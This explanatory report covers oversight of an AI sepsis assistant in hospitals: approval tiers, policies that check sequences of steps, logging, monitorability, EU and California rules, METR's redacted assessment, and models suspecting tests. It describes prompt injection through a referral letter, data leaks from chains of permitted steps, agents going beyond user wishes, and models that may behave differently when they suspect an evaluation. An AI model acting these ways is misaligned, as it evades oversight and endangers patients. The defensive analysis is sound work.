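The most useful things to ask for are practical:

- the exact version of the model, and notice before the supplier changes or withdraws it
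- results on medical tasks, including the ones the model did badly
- known failure modes when the model uses tools
- whether the supplier keeps the hospital's data or trains on them
- help with investigating an incident, including logs on the supplier's servers

The version matters because the company can't calculate the hash of a model it reaches only over a network. It can run a fixed set of a few hundred test cases every night, which would reveal a large change in behaviour but not a small one.

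The company can partly make up for not knowing what is in the training data by testing the model on data that the supplier cannot have used. Published medical cases are unsuitable because the training data may have included the answers. Records of recent admissions to hospitals that have never shared their records are much better, and an auditor can trace them in the usual way.

### Deciding which actions need approval

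With the alert, a nurse could review each warning and decide what to do. The assistant may take 30 actions after a single warning, most of them in seconds. At the seventh hospital, 116 warnings a month would produce 3,480 actions. If someone had to approve each action and took a minute to review it, the work would take 58 hours a month, and most of the actions would be requests to open a page of notes.

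*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives three reasons why approval alone is not enough oversight. A large number of agents will generate more requests than people can meaningfully review. An agent may also have done something wrong before it reaches the point of approval, and someone can manipulate it into getting there through a series of harmless-looking steps.

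Figures from programming agents suggest that people stop approving individual actions quite quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with experience of around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. In March the company added that users accepted 93% of the permission requests they saw.

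Anthropic attributes this to a change in method, with experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Experienced users did interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but automation bias would also produce more automatic approval, and the 93% is as ambiguous as any override rate. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check what the accepted actions did.

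A better arrangement is to require approval only for certain actions, based on how hard they are to undo and how much harm they could do.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Drafting a summary: no approval; staff check a sample later | Messaging the doctor: no approval, but a limit on messages per hour |
| **High stakes** | Moving a patient up the list: goes ahead, and the doctor sees the change at once and can reverse it | Ordering antibiotics: a doctor approves every order |

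If each warning leads to one antibiotic order, the doctors now have 116 orders to approve a month, about four a day, instead of 3,480 a month. They have time to check each patient's allergies, and a request is unusual enough to attract attention.

An action's category can change within an hour, because an order is easy to cancel only until a nurse gives the first dose. Moving one patient up the list also moves others down, and a doctor may not notice who lost a place. The company should not let the assistant classify its own actions, because an agent that has misunderstood a task may also misjudge the stakes.

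It also matters whether a rule is an instruction to the model or a control in the system around it. The Model Spec asks models to prefer reversible actions and keep side effects in proportion to the task, but Mowshowitz points out that the October version moved this guidance from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Kaptein and colleagues note more generally that instructions lower the chance of a forbidden action but can't prevent it. The hospital's prescribing system should therefore refuse any order from the assistant that lacks a doctor's confirmation, whatever the model has been told.

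An auditor can first check the assistant's permissions in the hospital's systems for actions missing from the company's classification. Next she can take a random sample of actions the assistant took without approval and check whether someone could have undone each one. To test the doctors, she can insert wrong orders in a simulation, such as penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, and count how many they approve.

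Developers are also handing some approvals to a second AI model. When Anthropic introduced such a mode for Claude Code in March 2026, it reported that the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. This may be an improvement on a person who approves file tidying without reading the request, but it would be a poor safeguard for decisions about antibiotics.

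### Harm from a sequence of permitted steps

Monitoring the alert meant counting the cases it caught and missed, but the assistant can cause harm even if each of its actions is permitted. In the simplest example from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent reads a database and then sends an email outside the organisation. It has permission to do both, and neither action looks wrong alone, but together they may leak confidential data.

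The sepsis assistant could do this by accident. It may read patients' notes and search a public medical website for drug interactions. If it puts a patient's age, town and rare diagnosis into the search box, it sends health data outside the hospital, and a filter that looks for names would not detect it.

An attack could also cause a violation. Someone could hide instructions in a referral letter, and the assistant could follow them when it reads the letter as part of the notes. Sometimes the violation involves two agents. At a bank, one agent may read about a pending merger and another may send messages to the trading desk. If the first agent's information reaches the second, the bank has broken its own information barrier, even though each agent stayed within its permissions.

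Kaptein and colleagues propose checking each step against everything that came before it. A policy is a function that takes four inputs and returns the probability of a violation:

*p* = *f*(agent, steps so far, proposed next step, state of the organisation)

For the assistant, one policy could return 1 if the agent has opened a patient's record and is now trying to send text to an outside website, and 0 otherwise. Software outside the agent applies the policy and can block the step, ask a person or let it through. Ordinary access control is the special case in which the policy ignores the agent's earlier steps.

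Small risks also add up over a long run. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a violation, a run of 200 steps has about an 18% chance of at least one. A limit that looks strict for one step can therefore allow far too much risk over the whole task.

The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments, and its success depends largely on whether anyone can write good policies. The rule about outside websites would block harmless searches, such as one for the usual dose of a common drug, and doctors might ask for an exemption. Before relying on such rules, the company should replay recorded runs, some with known violations, and count the violations the software misses and the harmless steps it stops.

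The log has to support the same reasoning. For each run, the assistant should record:

- the task, the model version and the instructions in force
- every step in order, with its inputs and outputs
- the source and sensitivity of any data it used
- any other agent it gave work to, and the permissions that agent had
- each approval, who gave it and what that person saw on the screen

Janssen's criterion is that a record must contain the relation on which a finding depends, so the record must include the data's source. Some information about sources will still be lost. Janssen notes that a summary can destroy the link between a fact and its source, and that agent logs will not show a person copying something from one screen to another.

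Many developers also use one AI model to watch another. The monitor reads the agent's actions and often its written reasoning. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, calls a system "monitorable" to the extent that such checks can catch it misbehaving. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that in the institute's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. A company that relies on reading an agent's reasoning should repeat its tests with every new model.

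### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The sepsis company can't examine the most serious risks of the model it rents, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Act gives that task to the model's provider. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet these duties. Providers that follow its safety and security chapter supply four main kinds of evidence.

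In a safety framework, the provider writes down how it will identify and measure risks, what level of risk it will accept, and what it will do as a model approaches that level. The framework must cover at least four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

Before releasing a model, the provider gives the Commission's AI Office a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion invalid. The report includes a specification of how the model should behave, such as the Model Spec, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples help a reader understand a test, but if all five look fine, they rule out only failure rates above about 45%.

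Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model unless the provider can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. Providers could come to rely on the second exception routinely if evaluators remain scarce.

The provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit is 5 days for a serious security breach, such as theft of the model, and 10 days for a death.

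A provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but doing so does not give it a presumption of conformity. The Commission has found the Code adequate and said it would focus on whether signatories follow it. If the AI Office thinks a signatory's model is still too dangerous, it does not have to start by presuming that the provider complies.

Most of the largest Western developers signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Act's duties still apply to Meta, so it has to show compliance another way.

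California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers similar ground with less outside checking.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties | Binding law |
| Main threshold | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | More than 10²⁶ calculations and annual revenue above $500 million |
| Framework and report | Sent to the AI Office; summaries published where necessary | Published by the developer |
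| Outside evaluation | Expected, with exceptions | Not required; the developer says how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must give the reason, describe the kind of information they removed as far as they can, and keep the full version for five years. The EU's AI Office should receive the full text, but the public may see only a summary.

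### An assessment with most of its key evidence redacted

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to find out how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. This matters for safety because a developer whose models improve faster than expected has less time to test them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people working at the company for eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free for the work.

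METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier pace. An estimate from one index of test scores was 1.9 times, but it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer.

Readers can't check much more than that. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers, which is a serious concern if one thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests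 that the US Congress should demand the full report.

The agreement did protect METR's readers by letting METR publish its main conclusions about risk and say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

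Access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

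In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones.

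METR has criticised Anthropic before, which is some reason to trust METR's independence. In May, METR (2026) found that the same section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. But this kind of access depends on the developer's consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

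### Models that suspect a test

UK AISI tested a Claude model before release and found that access alone may not be enough to check how a model behaves. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had reported about 29% in its main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show a trend.

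A model may behave the same whether or not it detects signs of a test. But good behaviour during an evaluation is weaker evidence if the model could have adjusted its behaviour for the test, much as Volkswagen's cars did for the emissions test.

Suppose a model never breaks the rules when it suspects a test and breaks them in 5% of cases when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of an evaluator's scenarios, she will see violations in 0.2% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, it will break the rules in 4.5% of them, more than 20 times the rate she saw. If it suspects a test as often in real use as in her scenarios, her estimate is about right. She therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work, which only the developer and its customers can measure.

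Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models did, and that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI has tried to address this problem in its Model Spec with a rule, at the highest level of authority, that requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a test. If a model followed that rule reliably, its suspicions would matter much less, but an evaluator would have to establish that reliability with a test that the model might also recognise.

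The sepsis company could make its tests more realistic by replaying real admissions through the assistant, with the hospital's own screens, delays and spelling mistakes, instead of writing neat scenarios. It should also compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on the wards, because a large difference would be a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology wants control to rest less on tests before release and more on releasing models in stages, watching them in use, handling incidents and renewing permission regularly. The hospital could start by using the assistant on one ward for three months, with a doctor approving every order, and require a written decision before adding a second ward.
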